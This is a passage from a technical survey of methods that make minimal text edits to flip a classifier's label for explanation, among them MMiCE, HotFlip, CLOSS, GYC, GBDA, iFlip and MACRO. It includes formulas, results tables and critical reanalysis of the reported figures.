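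The inverse gradient did somewhat better than the ordinary one, but the evidence is weak and the rationale for the method is unclear. Across the six settings in the results table, the flip rate averages 99.2% for the inverse gradient and 96.0% for the ordinary one, although the thesis states 98.7% and 95.1%. Most of the difference comes from one setting, in which the ordinary gradient reached only 85.6%. Without that setting, the averages are 99.1% and 98.1%. The inverse gradient's edited reports were also slightly more fluent, with an average perplexity of 336 rather than 350. With Levenshtein distance, it also did better in a smaller test on 100 reports, but Benoit Cea lacked the computing budget to repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds.

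#### Choosing edits by Levenshtein distance, cosine similarity or MAUVE

Benoit Cea's main hypothesis is that MiCE would produce better text if it chose edits with a measure suited to the subject matter. MMiCE can use Levenshtein distance, cosine similarity between average word embeddings, or MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of machine-written texts resembles a collection of human-written ones. The table shows the average perplexity of the edited texts (lower is better) under each measure, for some of the settings in the thesis. "Language" is the language of the label given to the editor.

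| Texts and editor | Language | Originals | Levenshtein | Cosine | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, T5 | English | 256 | 321 | 320 | 319 |
| Film reviews, T5 | Spanish | 256 | 311 | 316 | 315 |
| Tweets, mT5 | English | 1,072 | 1,778 | 2,065 | 2,464 |
| Tweets, mT5 | Spanish | 1,072 | 2,575 | 1,580 | 1,443 |
| Radiology, mT5, inverse gradient | English | 166 | 334 | 335 | 336 |
| Radiology, mT5, inverse gradient | Spanish | 166 | 310 | 347 | 353 |

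The choice of measure made almost no difference on film reviews, but on tweets the ranking of the three measures reversed completely when the label changed from English to Spanish. Benoit Cea takes the Spanish result as partial support for the hypothesis, since MAUVE did best there on text with a very distinctive style. But the English result for the same tweets is equally strong evidence against it, and MAUVE came last in both radiology rows.

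The averages are also unstable. For film reviews with T5, English labels and MAUVE, average perplexity was 71 in a test on 100 reviews and 319 in a test on 1,000. A few extreme values probably dominate the larger average. Benoit Cea notes that the main rankings were the same in both tests, but differences of one or two per cent mean little when the averages vary this much.

The way MMiCE uses the measure may also limit its influence. The published algorithm ranks candidates by the probability of the contrast label and uses the measure only to break ties, which are rare because probabilities have many decimal places. It then uses the measure to choose among up to three successful texts in the beam, which were already selected for their high probability. If the program follows this algorithm, the measure should have little effect on the flip rate. Yet with English labels and the ordinary gradient,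 the radiology flip rate was 85.6% with Levenshtein distance and 99.7% with MAUVE. A gap that large on 1,000 reports is very unlikely to be chance, so the runs may have differed in some other way.

MAUVE itself is a poor fit for this task. To compare two collections, it converts every text into a vector, groups the vectors into clusters, and calculates what share of each collection falls into each cluster. This gives two distributions, P and Q. It then forms mixtures

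R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for λ between 0 and 1

and measures how far P and Q each diverge from every mixture. In the thesis's version, exp(−divergence) for P and for Q gives one point per mixture, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. A score of 1 means that the distributions are identical.

MMiCE's formal definition requires the distance between one original and one candidate. When MAUVE compares two single texts, each text's distribution puts all its weight on one cluster. If both texts are in the same cluster, the distributions P and Q are identical and MAUVE is 1. If they are in different clusters, the Kullback–Leibler divergences are −log λ and −log(1 − λ). The curve is then the straight line through the points (λ, 1 − λ), and MAUVE, the area under it, is 1/2. Since these are the only two possible values, an edit of one word will usually get the same score as an edit of ten.

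Other ways to apply MAUVE to a single edit are not much better. Comparing the candidate with the whole set of original texts would raise its score for falling into a common cluster, even if it had moved away from its own original. Adding it to a set of 1,000 edited texts would change the distribution by only a thousandth. On film reviews, the search was also about three times slower with MAUVE than with Levenshtein distance. MAUVE could be useful for comparing the complete output of two editing methods, but edit distance is better for choosing between two edits of the same text.

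## Optimising in embedding space and combining substitutions

MiCE uses only the size of the classifier's gradient. Other methods also use its direction, to find the replacement words. The most direct approach treats the text's embeddings as adjustable numbers and keeps the classifier fixed. If E is the list of embeddings, the program repeats the step

E ← E − η · ∇ℓ(E), with ℓ(E) = −log p(y′ | E)

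until the classifier outputs the contrast label y′. Here η is a small step size. Wachter and colleagues' method for tabular data works in much the same way. The hard part with text is turning the moved embeddings back into words.

### Why the nearest word is a poor choice

One solution is to replace each moved embedding with the word whose embedding is nearest, but this can undo the edit. In the earlier toy text "overlong but gripping", the word "gripping" has the embedding (1, 1), and the gradient of the positive logit is (0.9, 0.2). Suppose that the gradient stays constant and the label changes once this logit has fallen by 0.6. The shortest move that changes the label ends at about (0.36, 0.86). This point is 1.93 from "dull", at (−1, −0.5), but 0.65 from "gripping", so choosing the nearest word restores the original text and label.

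If the vocabulary also contains "grip", at (0.2, 0.9), the result is "overlong but grip". This changes the label but isn't grammatical, because the distance between embeddings doesn't depend on the surrounding words.

Both problems are likely to be worse in a real classifier, where embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and words are far apart. The optimiser can also change the label by moving many embeddings slightly, without bringing any of them close to another word. Penalising distance from the original keeps the edit small, but makes it even more likely that the nearest word is the one already there.

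### HotFlip's estimate

A program can avoid this problem by considering only moves that end at real words. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient to estimate the effect of every such move at once. They represent each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. If J is the classifier's loss, replacing token a with token b at position i changes the loss by approximately

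∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾ = (e_b − e_a) · ∇J

where e_a and e_b are the two tokens' embeddings and ∇J is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position i. The predicted fall of 2.1 in the positive logit when "dull" replaced "gripping" was an estimate of this kind. One forward and one backward pass provide estimates for all 11.5 million single-token replacements in a 230-token review. Measuring the effects exactly would take a forward pass for each.

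To make several changes, HotFlip uses beam search. It recalculates the gradient after each replacement and adds up the estimates along the way.

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed the method to fool classifiers that read text one character at a time. In a news item about the township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from "world" to "science and technology", which the classifier gave a probability of 95%. For classifiers that read whole words, they tried to preserve meaning by requiring the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, and the two words' embeddings to have a cosine similarity above 0.8. Under these and other constraints, they found adversarial examples with one or two replacements for only 41 test sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

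They explain that without such constraints HotFlip might replace "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie", and that the classifier ought to change its label in that case. Contrastive edits need this kind of replacement, so dropping the constraints and minimising the loss for the contrast label turns HotFlip into an editing method. However, it has no way to prefer words that fit the sentence.

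### How CLOSS finds its candidates

Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, address the problem of fit with a language model. Their method, CLOSS, first moves the embeddings to minimise

CE(M(E′), y′) + Σⱼ |e′ⱼ − eⱼ|

The left-hand term is the cross-entropy, which is low when the classifier M gives the contrast label a high probability. The right-hand term is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute changes. It pulls each number back towards its original value with the same force however small the change, so numbers that contribute little to the new label tend not to move. A squared penalty pulls more weakly as a change shrinks, so it would leave many small changes in place. The formula has no weight to balance the two terms.

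CLOSS chooses words using a language-model head, a final layer that gives every word in the vocabulary a score at each position, rather than by looking for the nearest word. It feeds the moved embeddings through the classifier's own encoder and then through this head. The encoder processes the whole text, so a word's score depends on its context as well as on the moved embedding. Classifiers such as BERT start out as language models with such a head, but training on the classification task changes the encoder, and the old head no longer matches it. Pope and Fern therefore retrain the head on the 1,000 texts they want to edit, a step they describe as very fast.

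After each of K = 30 optimisation steps, the program adds the highest-scoring new word at every position to that position's list, leaving out the original word. This gives 30 candidate substitutions per position, collected throughout the optimisation rather than only at its end point. Early candidates come from embeddings close to the original text, and later ones from embeddings further along the path towards the contrast label.

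### Scoring substitutions together

Some substitutions work only in combination. In the earlier review, the probability of "positive" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 only when both "superb" and "gripping" are gone. Substitution A replaces "superb" with "clumsy", B replaces "gripping" with "tedious", and C replaces "film" with "movie", which has no effect.

| Substitutions made | P(positive) | Label | Fall in P |
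|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Positive | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | Positive | 0 |
| A and B | 0.2 | Negative | 0.7 |
| A and C | 0.9 | Positive | 0 |
| B and C | 0.9 | Positive | 0 |

Tested alone, A and B look as useless as C. CLOSS instead tests substitutions in coalitions, which are sets of simultaneous substitutions at different positions. If V(L) is how far coalition L moves the prediction towards the contrast label, the score of a substitution s is

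SV(s) = (mean V of coalitions that contain s) − (mean V of coalitions that don't)

With coalitions of two, A and B each score (0.7 + 0)/2 − 0 = 0.35. C does no harm but scores 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, because every pair that includes it leaves out A or B. In real texts, with hundreds of substitutions, this effect is much weaker.

Pope and Fern call these scores Shapley values. True Shapley values average over coalitions of every size, whereas CLOSS uses a single size to save computation. CLOSS also limits the share of tokens that an edit may change. It keeps only the positions with the highest gradient scores, up to that limit, and makes each coalition half as large as the limit.

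The number of coalitions needed doesn't depend on the length of the text. In an 80-token review with a cap of 15%, CLOSS keeps 12 positions, which have 360 candidate substitutions, and uses coalitions of 6. Pope and Fern want to test each substitution w = 5 times on average, or 1,800 tests in total. Each coalition tests 6 substitutions at once, so 300 coalitions are enough. A review twice as long has 720 substitutions and needs 3,600 tests, but its coalitions contain 12 substitutions, so the answer is still 300. In general, for n tokens and a cap of C,

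(w · K · C · n) / (C · n / 2) = 2wK = 2 × 5 × 30 = 300

The scores are probably less precise for longer texts, however, because the result for each coalition then reflects more changes at once.

Beam search builds the edit from these scores. It starts from the original text and extends each text in the beam in b = 15 ways, each time adding one of the highest-scoring substitutions still available. The program ranks the results by the probability of the contrast label minus the share of tokens changed, and keeps the best 15. The search stops as soon as the classifier outputs the contrast label. It tries single substitutions before pairs and pairs before threes, whereas MiCE starts by rewriting a quarter of the text. It can still miss a smaller edit, because it tests only a few of the possible combinations at each size.

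### Results on short film reviews

Pope and Fern tested CLOSS on 1,000 film reviews of up to 100 words, averaging 57. No edit could change more than 15% of the tokens. The classifier was RoBERTa, with an accuracy of 97.1%. They tuned HotFlip for the comparison by widening its beam from 10 to 100 and making it try different positions each time it extended a text. They ran BERT-Attack, an adversarial method that takes replacement words from BERT, without its usual constraints on meaning.

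| Method | Failures | Tokens changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 4.2% | 3.1% | 72.4 |
| CLOSS without moving the embeddings | 7.3% | 3.3% | 63.3 |
| CLOSS without retraining the head | 5.5% | 3.2% | 73.7 |
| CLOSS without Shapley values | 9.4% | 5.7% | 84.5 |
| HotFlip, tuned | 7.1% | 5.1% | 122 |
| HotFlip, default settings | 37.0% | 6.5% | 145 |
| BERT-Attack, unconstrained | 6.3% | 4.4% | 78.2 |

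The averages for tokens changed cover only successful edits, but that doesn't explain CLOSS's advantage here, because it succeeded more often than tuned HotFlip and still changed fewer tokens. On QNLI, a dataset where the classifier decides whether a passage answers a question, CLOSS failed more often than tuned HotFlip (5.1% of inputs versus 3.4%), though its edits were again smaller and had lower perplexity.

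Methods can make small edits without optimising in embedding space. TIGTEC's edits to short film reviews were almost as small as those made with such optimisation, although the results come from a separate study.

The Shapley scores make CLOSS slower. It ran the classifier 558 times per review on average, compared with 305 times for tuned HotFlip.

#### What the ablations show

Moving the embeddings reduced failures from 7.3% to 4.2%, but it made the text less natural, as measured by GPT-2. Pope and Fern suggest that optimisation can produce "unnatural" embeddings, unlike any that the language model has processed in real text. They recommend the version without optimisation when natural text matters most. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) uses that version, so its results for "CLOSS" don't test the optimisation.

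Removing the Shapley values hurt performance the most, more than doubling the number of failures and nearly doubling the size of the edits. Even with a wider beam, and so more runs of the classifier, this version didn't make up the difference.

Even so, the result doesn't prove that testing substitutions in combination is what helps. The reduced version ranked substitutions by the gradient score of the original token instead of by Shapley values. That score is the same for all 30 candidates at a position, so the ranking couldn't separate good replacement words from bad ones, and it also contained no information about combinations. A fairer test would score each substitution alone, which would take about 260 classifier runs for an average review, slightly fewer than the 300 for coalitions.

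Most of the remaining failures come from the limited budget. Using ten times as many candidates per position reduced failures from 4.2% to 0.4%, but this required 3,000 coalitions instead of 300. A beam of 100 reduced failures to 0.9%, and testing each substitution ten times as often reduced them to 2.1%.

#### What people thought of the edits

Pope and Fern had eight people rank edits by grammatical correctness, with two people ranking each set. The edits were to 100 reviews of at most 50 tokens, and the classifier was BERT. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.54 for CLOSS, 1.68 for BERT-Attack and 2.50 for tuned HotFlip. CLOSS's lead over HotFlip is statistically significant, but Pope and Fern report no such result for its small lead over BERT-Attack. They included only reviews that all three methods could edit, so the ranking may not hold for harder texts. They also didn't ask whether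 the edits helped anyone understand the classifier.

Individual edits can suggest what a classifier relies on. One review calls an episode of the detective series *Columbo* "one of the best" and praises its plot and actors. Replacing "best" with "worst" changed BERT's label, even though all the other praise remained. On QNLI, the question "Who were the ESPN Deportes commentators for Super Bowl 50?" came with a passage that doesn't answer it. When CLOSS replaced "commentators" with "agreements", the classifier decided that the passage did answer the question, apparently because the passage contains the word "agreement". The edited question makes no sense, but it suggests that the classifier relies on shared words.

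#### Limits of CLOSS

CLOSS can substitute tokens but can't insert or delete them. It sometimes works around this by turning a word into a nonword. In one review, it changed "I loved this mini series" to "I lovedoo mini series", which removes the praise without replacing it. An editor that could delete words could have deleted "loved" instead.

CLOSS also needs full access to the classifier, which must be built on a pretrained language model.

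### Steering GPT-2 with a classifier

Another way to avoid looking for the nearest word is to adjust a language model's hidden states and let it write the text. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called GYC. As GPT-2 writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for each earlier token and uses them to predict the next one. GYC adds a learned perturbation to these numbers and leaves the model's weights unchanged. PPLM, the steering method discussed earlier, does the same, but GYC adds a step that keeps the output close to a particular text.

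In this step, GYC adjusts the perturbation until GPT-2 reproduces the original sentence. Reconstructing all the words at once didn't work, so the program goes from left to right. It moves on when GPT-2 reproduces the current word and goes back if an earlier word is lost. It then lowers the weight on reconstruction from 1 to 0.02 and maximises

λ_r · (score for the wanted label) + λ_H · (entropy) + λ_p · log p(original text)

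The entropy term rewards variety among the outputs. If a classifier can take GPT-2's word probabilities as input, its score has a gradient that GYC can follow. Otherwise GYC uses REINFORCE, which samples several texts, scores each one with the classifier, and raises the probability of those with high scores.

Madaan and colleagues state that GYC works without retraining GPT-2, and they optimise a new perturbation for every input. Some later descriptions get this wrong. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists GYC among methods that learn from a collection of annotated edits, and McAleese and Keane describe its GPT-2 as fine-tuned.

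In the main experiments, GYC steered its edits using feedback from a small classifier that Madaan and colleagues trained themselves. This classifier averages word embeddings and applies a linear layer. They then measured success by counting how often the edits changed the label predicted by XLNet, a much larger network. Because GYC didn't use XLNet's feedback, the edits don't explain XLNet's predictions.

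GYC's edits changed XLNet's label 70% of the time on Yelp reviews, 43% on AG News and 72% on DBpedia. A flip rate that counts any change of label can be misleading. DBpedia has 14 categories, so almost any new text is likely to get a different label from the original. A version of PPLM that saw only the first two words of each input scored 75% there, mostly by writing something unrelated.

GYC's edits also tend to be large. It turned "The wait staff is lazy and never asks if we need anything" into "The wait staff and volunteers are always ready to offer their assistance". The new sentence is fluent and reverses the complaint, but it keeps only four of the twelve original words. Madaan and colleagues add that reconstruction takes a lot of computation for longer sentences. Their Yelp sentences had at most 15 words.

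### Optimising a distribution over words

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) presents GBDA, a method that optimises a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position instead of moving the embeddings freely. A matrix Θ holds one adjustable number for every position and every word in the vocabulary. Applying softmax to row i gives the word probabilities πᵢ at position i.

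Sampling a word from πᵢ is a discrete step, so it has no useful gradient. GBDA replaces it with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise g to every number and divides by a temperature T:

π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T)

The classifier then receives a weighted average of word embeddings, Σⱼ π̃ᵢⱼ eⱼ. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one word, so the average is close to that word's embedding. This keeps the optimiser near real words from the start, whereas methods that move freely through embedding space map the result back to words only at the end.

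GBDA minimises the attack loss plus two penalties:

attack loss + λ_lm · (language model's loss) + λ_sim · (loss of similarity to the original)

The language-model penalty keeps the text fluent, as one of Guo and colleagues' comparisons shows. A news item labelled "world" begins "Turkey a step closer to Brussels". With the penalty, "European Commission" in the text became "eurozone Union" and the label changed to "business". Without it, the label also changed, but the text contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations".

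After the optimisation, GBDA samples up to 100 complete texts and stops at the first one that changes the label. It has to check actual texts because the loss is computed on averaged embeddings, and a text made of real words can fail even when the loss is low. GBDA also samples each position separately, so the words may not fit together, as can happen when BERT fills several gaps at once. In the tests it reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 93.0% to 3.0% and took about 20 seconds per text.

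As an attack, GBDA is supposed to preserve the text's meaning. The similarity penalty therefore discourages reversals such as "superb" to "dull", which an explanation may need. A penalty on the expected number of replaced tokens would suit contrastive edits better:

Σᵢ (1 − πᵢ(xᵢ))

where πᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability of keeping the original token. This sum has a gradient, so it would fit into the same optimisation, and the attack loss could aim for a chosen label.

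GBDA's other main limit would remain. It can only replace tokens, because Θ has a fixed number of rows. *SPARTA* (2025), which uses GBDA as a baseline, calls this GBDA's main limitation and instead searches the internal space of a text autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into numbers and reconstructs the text from them.

### Later methods

Later attacks take a similar approach to GBDA. *TextGrad* (2022) also optimises continuous variables and samples real tokens from them, but it chooses the positions and the replacement words together. *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (2023) applies multi-step quantization, which converts continuous values to discrete ones in stages.

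Gradients can also guide diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from corrupted data in many small steps, by moving the result towards a wanted property at each step. *ParaGuide* (2023) uses this for style transfer. It paraphrases the input, then reconstructs the text with a diffusion model while gradients move it towards the new style. The gradients can come from any differentiable loss, so in principle a fixed classifier could supply them. But paraphrasing the whole text first discards wording that a minimal edit should keep. *EdiText* (2025) also uses diffusion language models for editing.

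Some diffusion models work directly on discrete tokens, which again leaves no gradient to follow. *CtrlDiff* (2025) guides such a model with a classifier trained on partly corrupted text. This works for controlling what the model writes, but explaining a different classifier requires edits that change that classifier's output, and the guided edits may not.

Other methods change a representation of the whole text. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) alters one attribute in that representation and never produces an edited text, partly because some combinations of attributes don't correspond to any plausible text. This avoids converting the representation back into words, but leaves the user without an edit to read. *MUtE* (2026) uses a separate network to turn altered embeddings of short biographies back into text, for example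 after changing the person's gender. Some of the methods it was compared with scored well on word overlap because they barely changed the embedding and so reproduced the original text.

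## Asking a large language model to write and revise the edit

A large language model can write a complete edit from a plain instruction. It needs no masks and no training on texts from the same task, and it can insert, delete and reorder words. But it is usually a different network from the classifier, so it has no direct information about which changes will affect the classifier's prediction.

### One prompt, one attempt

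Bhattacharjee and colleagues present two versions of a method called FIZLE in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*. The naive version gives the language model the text and the classifier's predicted label, and asks for a minimal edit that changes the label. The guided version first asks which words led to the label, then asks for an edit to those words. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no example edits. The researchers left them out because good examples are hard to find for many tasks and prompts have a limited length.

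*Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers* (2023) describes an earlier pipeline with three steps. The language model names the general features behind the label, lists the words connected with those features, and changes as few of those words as it can. The classifier supplies the label at the start and tests the edited text at the end, but it does not influence the steps in between, so the features come from the language model's own interpretation of the text. In the film review whose label changed with its score, a language model might list the praise for the acting and leave the 7/10 unchanged.

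A language model asked to change a label will usually write a text that a reader would label differently, but the classifier's label may not change as intended. Wang and colleagues, who developed iFlip, give an example from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The first sentence describes a small girl pushing a pink scooter over grass, and the second is "The girl is outside." The classifier labelled the pair neutral, although the scene is clearly outdoors, and the contrast label was contradiction. The language model moved the girl indoors, which any reader would accept as a contradiction, but the classifier still output "neutral". When a later draft had her "indoors riding a pink scooter", the classifier labelled the second sentence as following from the first.

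The same edits can also have very different success rates on different classifiers. FIZLE's edits to the first sentence of SNLI pairs, written by LLaMA3.3-70B, changed 40.2% of BERT's labels and 75.9% of RoBERTa's. McAleese and Keane likewise found that edits by language models read naturally but often left a BERT classifier's label unchanged.

### Putting important words in the prompt

A prompt can give the language model some information about the classifier by listing the words with the highest attribution scores. In *FitCF*, Wang and colleagues call the zero-shot version of this approach ZeroCF. Their full method, FitCF, also includes demonstrations (worked examples of edits) in the prompt. The number of demonstrations affected performance more than anything else they varied. Demonstrations may help because they show the language model how small an edit should be and what form the answer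 should take, neither of which depends on the attribution scores.

CGG, which Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer published in 2025, also combines attributions with examples. It selects the 25% of words with the highest attribution scores and tells the language model to change those. In a 230-word review, the list contains about 57 words, which rules out much of the text but leaves most of the choice to the language model.

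In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the list helped weaker language models most. With the small model OLMo2-7B, CGG changed 88.5% of BERT's labels on film reviews, against 58.5% for FIZLE. With LLaMA3.3-70B, FIZLE did slightly better, at 92.4% against 88.7%. On SNLI, CGG did worse than FIZLE with all three language models they tested, probably because the label depends on how the two sentences relate, and a list of separate words doesn't describe that relation. CGG's edited news articles were also much less fluent than FIZLE's. With LLaMA3.3-70B, their average perplexity was 122, against 57 for FIZLE's.

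The list and the examples give the language model no feedback on whether its edit worked, and these methods do not try again if the first attempt fails.

### How iFlip revises an edit

iFlip sends failed edits back to the language model. It works in three steps:

1. The language model G receives the text x, the original label y and the contrast label y′, and writes a first draft x̃₀.
2. The classifier labels the draft. If the label is y′, iFlip returns the draft and stops.
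3. Otherwise, the language model receives the original text, the latest draft, both labels and some feedback fₖ. It writes a new draft, x̃ₖ = G(x, x̃ₖ₋₁, y, y′, fₖ), and iFlip goes back to step 2.

The main experiments allow up to five revisions of the first draft. Wang and colleagues test three types of feedback. Confidence feedback is the classifier's probability for its predicted label. Attribution feedback lists the highest-scoring 10% of words, or ten words if the text is short. For written feedback, the language model comments on its own draft, then revises it in response.

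According to the prompts in the paper, the language model writes these comments from the two texts and their intended labels. The classifier provides only the original label and the fact that the draft failed. Written feedback therefore works with a classifier that returns only a label. It takes longer than confidence feedback because every revision needs two responses from the language model. On AG News, OLMo2-7B took 17.9 hours with written feedback and 7.3 hours with confidence feedback.

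The table shows results with LLaMA3.3-70B as the writer and BERT as the classifier. Each cell gives the flip rate, counting any change of label, followed by the average cosine similarity to the original. Causal What-Ifs (Narendra and Chatterjee, 2025) also has a language model revise its own edits over several rounds, but without external feedback.

| Method | Film reviews | AG News | SNLI, first sentence edited | SNLI, second sentence edited |
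|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, naive | 0.924 / 0.868 | 0.416 / 0.707 | 0.402 / 0.903 | 0.534 / 0.929 |
| CGG | 0.887 / 0.869 | 0.526 / 0.694 | 0.307 / 0.846 | 0.271 / 0.937 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 0.922 / 0.788 | 0.636 / 0.461 | 0.372 / 0.816 | 0.420 / 0.904 |
| iFlip, confidence | 0.996 / 0.877 | 0.890 / 0.468 | 0.580 / 0.763 | 0.642 / 0.843 |
| iFlip, written | 0.996 / 0.895 | 0.900 / 0.527 | 0.566 / 0.821 | 0.680 / 0.861 |

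On AG News, iFlip with written feedback changed the label in 90.0% of cases, compared with 41.6% for FIZLE, but its similarity was lower (0.527 compared with 0.707). The similarity averages appear to include failed edits, because they stay the same when RoBERTa replaces BERT and a different set of edits succeeds. FIZLE's higher similarity therefore comes partly from edits too small to change the label. With Qwen3-32B as the writer, FIZLE had a similarity of 0.864 on AG News but changed only 16.4% of the labels.

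iFlip's advantage also depends on the classifier. When RoBERTa was the classifier, FIZLE changed 75.9% of SNLI labels by editing the first sentence and 82.1% by editing the second. iFlip with written feedback changed 73.0% and 81.5%, and its edits were less similar to the originals. If an ordinary rewrite is already enough to change the prediction, a loop has little to add.

### What each part of the loop contributes

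#### More rounds

On film reviews, iFlip made an average of only 0.13 revisions per review with OLMo2-7B, so its first draft must have succeeded at least 84% of the time. FIZLE, which makes only one attempt, succeeded 58.5% of the time with the same model. Most of the gap between the two methods must therefore come from something other than revision, possibly the prompt, since iFlip's includes a hint written for each task.

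Revision matters more on harder tasks. When OLMo2-7B could edit only the first sentence of an SNLI pair, fewer than 30% of its first drafts succeeded. The share of texts with at least one success kept rising over 15 rounds, but each round added less than the one before. With LLaMA3.3-70B and written feedback, similarity to the original text fell faster after the fourth round, so Wang and colleagues suggest stopping after three or four rounds when edits need to stay close to the original.

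Some texts get longer with revision but keep their original label. One SNLI pair describes a ballerina on the toes of one foot, followed by "The ballerina hates this." The classifier labelled it a contradiction, and the contrast label was neutral. Many readers would already call the pair neutral, since nothing in the description shows how she feels, so it isn't obvious what the language model should change. Over five rounds it moved her to a packed theatre, a park, a city stage and a crowded beach. The description grew from 22 words to 74, and the classifier's label never changed.

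#### Feedback

Wang and colleagues tested whether the content of the feedback matters by running the loop with no feedback, with randomly chosen words, and with the words that each attribution method ranked lowest. The table shows flip rates for some of these settings, all with OLMo2-7B as the writer. The last column is the unweighted average of the other four.

| Feedback | Film reviews | AG News | SNLI, first sentence | SNLI, second sentence | Average |
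|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.964 | 0.742 | 0.508 | 0.778 | 0.748 |
| Random words | 0.970 | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.764 | 0.800 |
| SHAP, highest-ranked words | 0.968 | 0.802 | 0.587 | 0.760 | 0.779 |
| SHAP, lowest-ranked words | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.612 | 0.780 | 0.783 |
| Confidence | 0.964 | 0.784 | 0.660 | 0.826 | 0.809 |
| Written | 0.984 | 0.735 | 0.638 | 0.770 | 0.782 |

Random words had a higher average than both SHAP's top words and written feedback. Across Wang and colleagues' four attribution methods and four tasks, pointing to the most important words led to a higher flip rate than pointing to the least important ones in only 9 of 16 comparisons, although they write that it consistently works better. The average gain was about 1%, but the edits were also about 11% smaller.

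Even with no feedback, the loop changed 74.2% of the labels on AG News, while FIZLE changed 30.8% with the same language model. The largest improvement therefore seems to come from the new prompt and from making several attempts and checking each one, rather than from the feedback's content. This may not hold for larger language models, which could make better use of the feedback.

Attribution helps MiCE much more than it helps a prompted language model, probably because MiCE's editor can only fill in the gaps, whereas a prompted model given a list of words to change can rewrite other words instead. Wang and colleagues observe that their models often rephrased whole sentences instead of changing the listed words.

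The feedback results also call for caution because the paper's prompts for confidence and attribution feedback state that the draft already has the desired label, and instruct the language model to bring it closer to the original. These prompts don't fit a loop that revises only failed drafts. If the main experiments used them, the language model received false information, and the results probably understate what such feedback can do. The prompts may instead belong to the experiments in which the loop continued after a success.

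Changing the written comments also had mixed effects. Asking Qwen3-32B for shorter comments reduced the flip rate from 59.6% to 42.2% for edits to the first SNLI sentence, and from 75.4% to 42.2% for edits to the second. On AG News, shorter comments raised it slightly, from 73.2% to 74.9%, and comments with less specific word suggestions raised it to 79.9%. Detailed comments apparently help with changing the logical relation between two sentences, but not with changing an article's topic.

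#### Stopping at the first success

When iFlip kept revising after a successful flip and returned its last draft, the flip rate fell. With OLMo2-7B and confidence feedback, it dropped from 78.4% to 50.7% on AG News and from 96.4% to 67.7% on film reviews. In one SNLI example, a man makes designs in the dirt outdoors. The second draft changed this to a man cleaning a carpet indoors, which produced the contrast label. The third draft added a man making designs on the ground outside, and the label went back to neutral.

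Stopping early avoids this, but it also makes iFlip return the first edit that works, even if a smaller one exists. A program could instead keep every successful edit and return the smallest. Continuing would then take more computation but could not make the returned edit larger.

In another example, a draft's label alternates between neutral and contradiction over several rounds, although the printed text never changes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to instability near the point where the classifier's label changes. But a fixed classifier should give the same text the same label every time, so either the drafts differed in a way not shown in the example, or the experiment had a fault.

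#### The user study

The user study, with three participants and ten news articles, is too small to settle much. On a six-point scale for overall satisfaction, iFlip with written feedback scored 5.13, FIZLE 2.93 and CGG 2.67. Participants judged how well each edit showed the way to a different outcome, so failed edits probably received low marks. FIZLE and CGG often fail on AG News, so the ratings may largely reflect the difference in flip rates.

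### Training the writer on its own successes and failures

iFlip queries the classifier anew for every text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, instead train the language model to write better edits in one attempt. Their language models edit texts that they classify themselves, in English, German, Chinese, Arabic, Swahili, Vietnamese and Russian.

#### Building the preference pairs

For each training text, the language model writes ten candidates. The prompt contains one example and asks for the most important words and suitable replacements. After removing duplicates, the program scores each candidate x′:

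score = w₁ · F + w₂ · A + w₃ · (1 − d/|x|)

F is 1 if the candidate gets the contrast label and 0 otherwise, d is the Levenshtein distance and |x| is the length of the original. A measures how far the candidate has moved the prediction. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1,

A = σ(z_y′(x′) − z_y(x′)) if the candidate succeeds, and A = σ(z_y(x) − z_y(x′)) if it fails

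where z_y is the logit of the original label and z_y′ that of the contrast label. A successful candidate therefore scores higher if the contrast label wins by a wide margin, and a failed one scores higher if it has weakened the original label.

Suppose all three weights are 1 and the language model has written these candidates:

| Candidate | F | A | Distance / length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
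| Small edit that succeeds | 1 | 0.73 | 0.2 | 2.53 |
| Large rewrite that succeeds | 1 | 0.95 | 1.6 | 1.35 |
| Small edit that fails | 0 | 0.62 | 0.1 | 1.52 |

The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred edit and the lowest-scoring one the rejected edit. In this example, the large rewrite is rejected even though it succeeds. Without the first candidate, the small, unsuccessful edit would be preferred. The method discards a text if none of its candidates changes the prediction. Otherwise it keeps the text, even if the preferred edit leaves the prediction unchanged. Any exact copy of the original becomes the rejected edit, which discourages the language model from returning texts unchanged.

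Training uses direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred edit w relative to the rejected edit l. If π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, the loss is

−log σ( β · [ log(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − log(π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)) ] )

The coefficient β, set to 0.2, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its frozen copy. With 600 to 800 pairs per language, training took 23 to 72 minutes on one H100 GPU.

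#### What training gains

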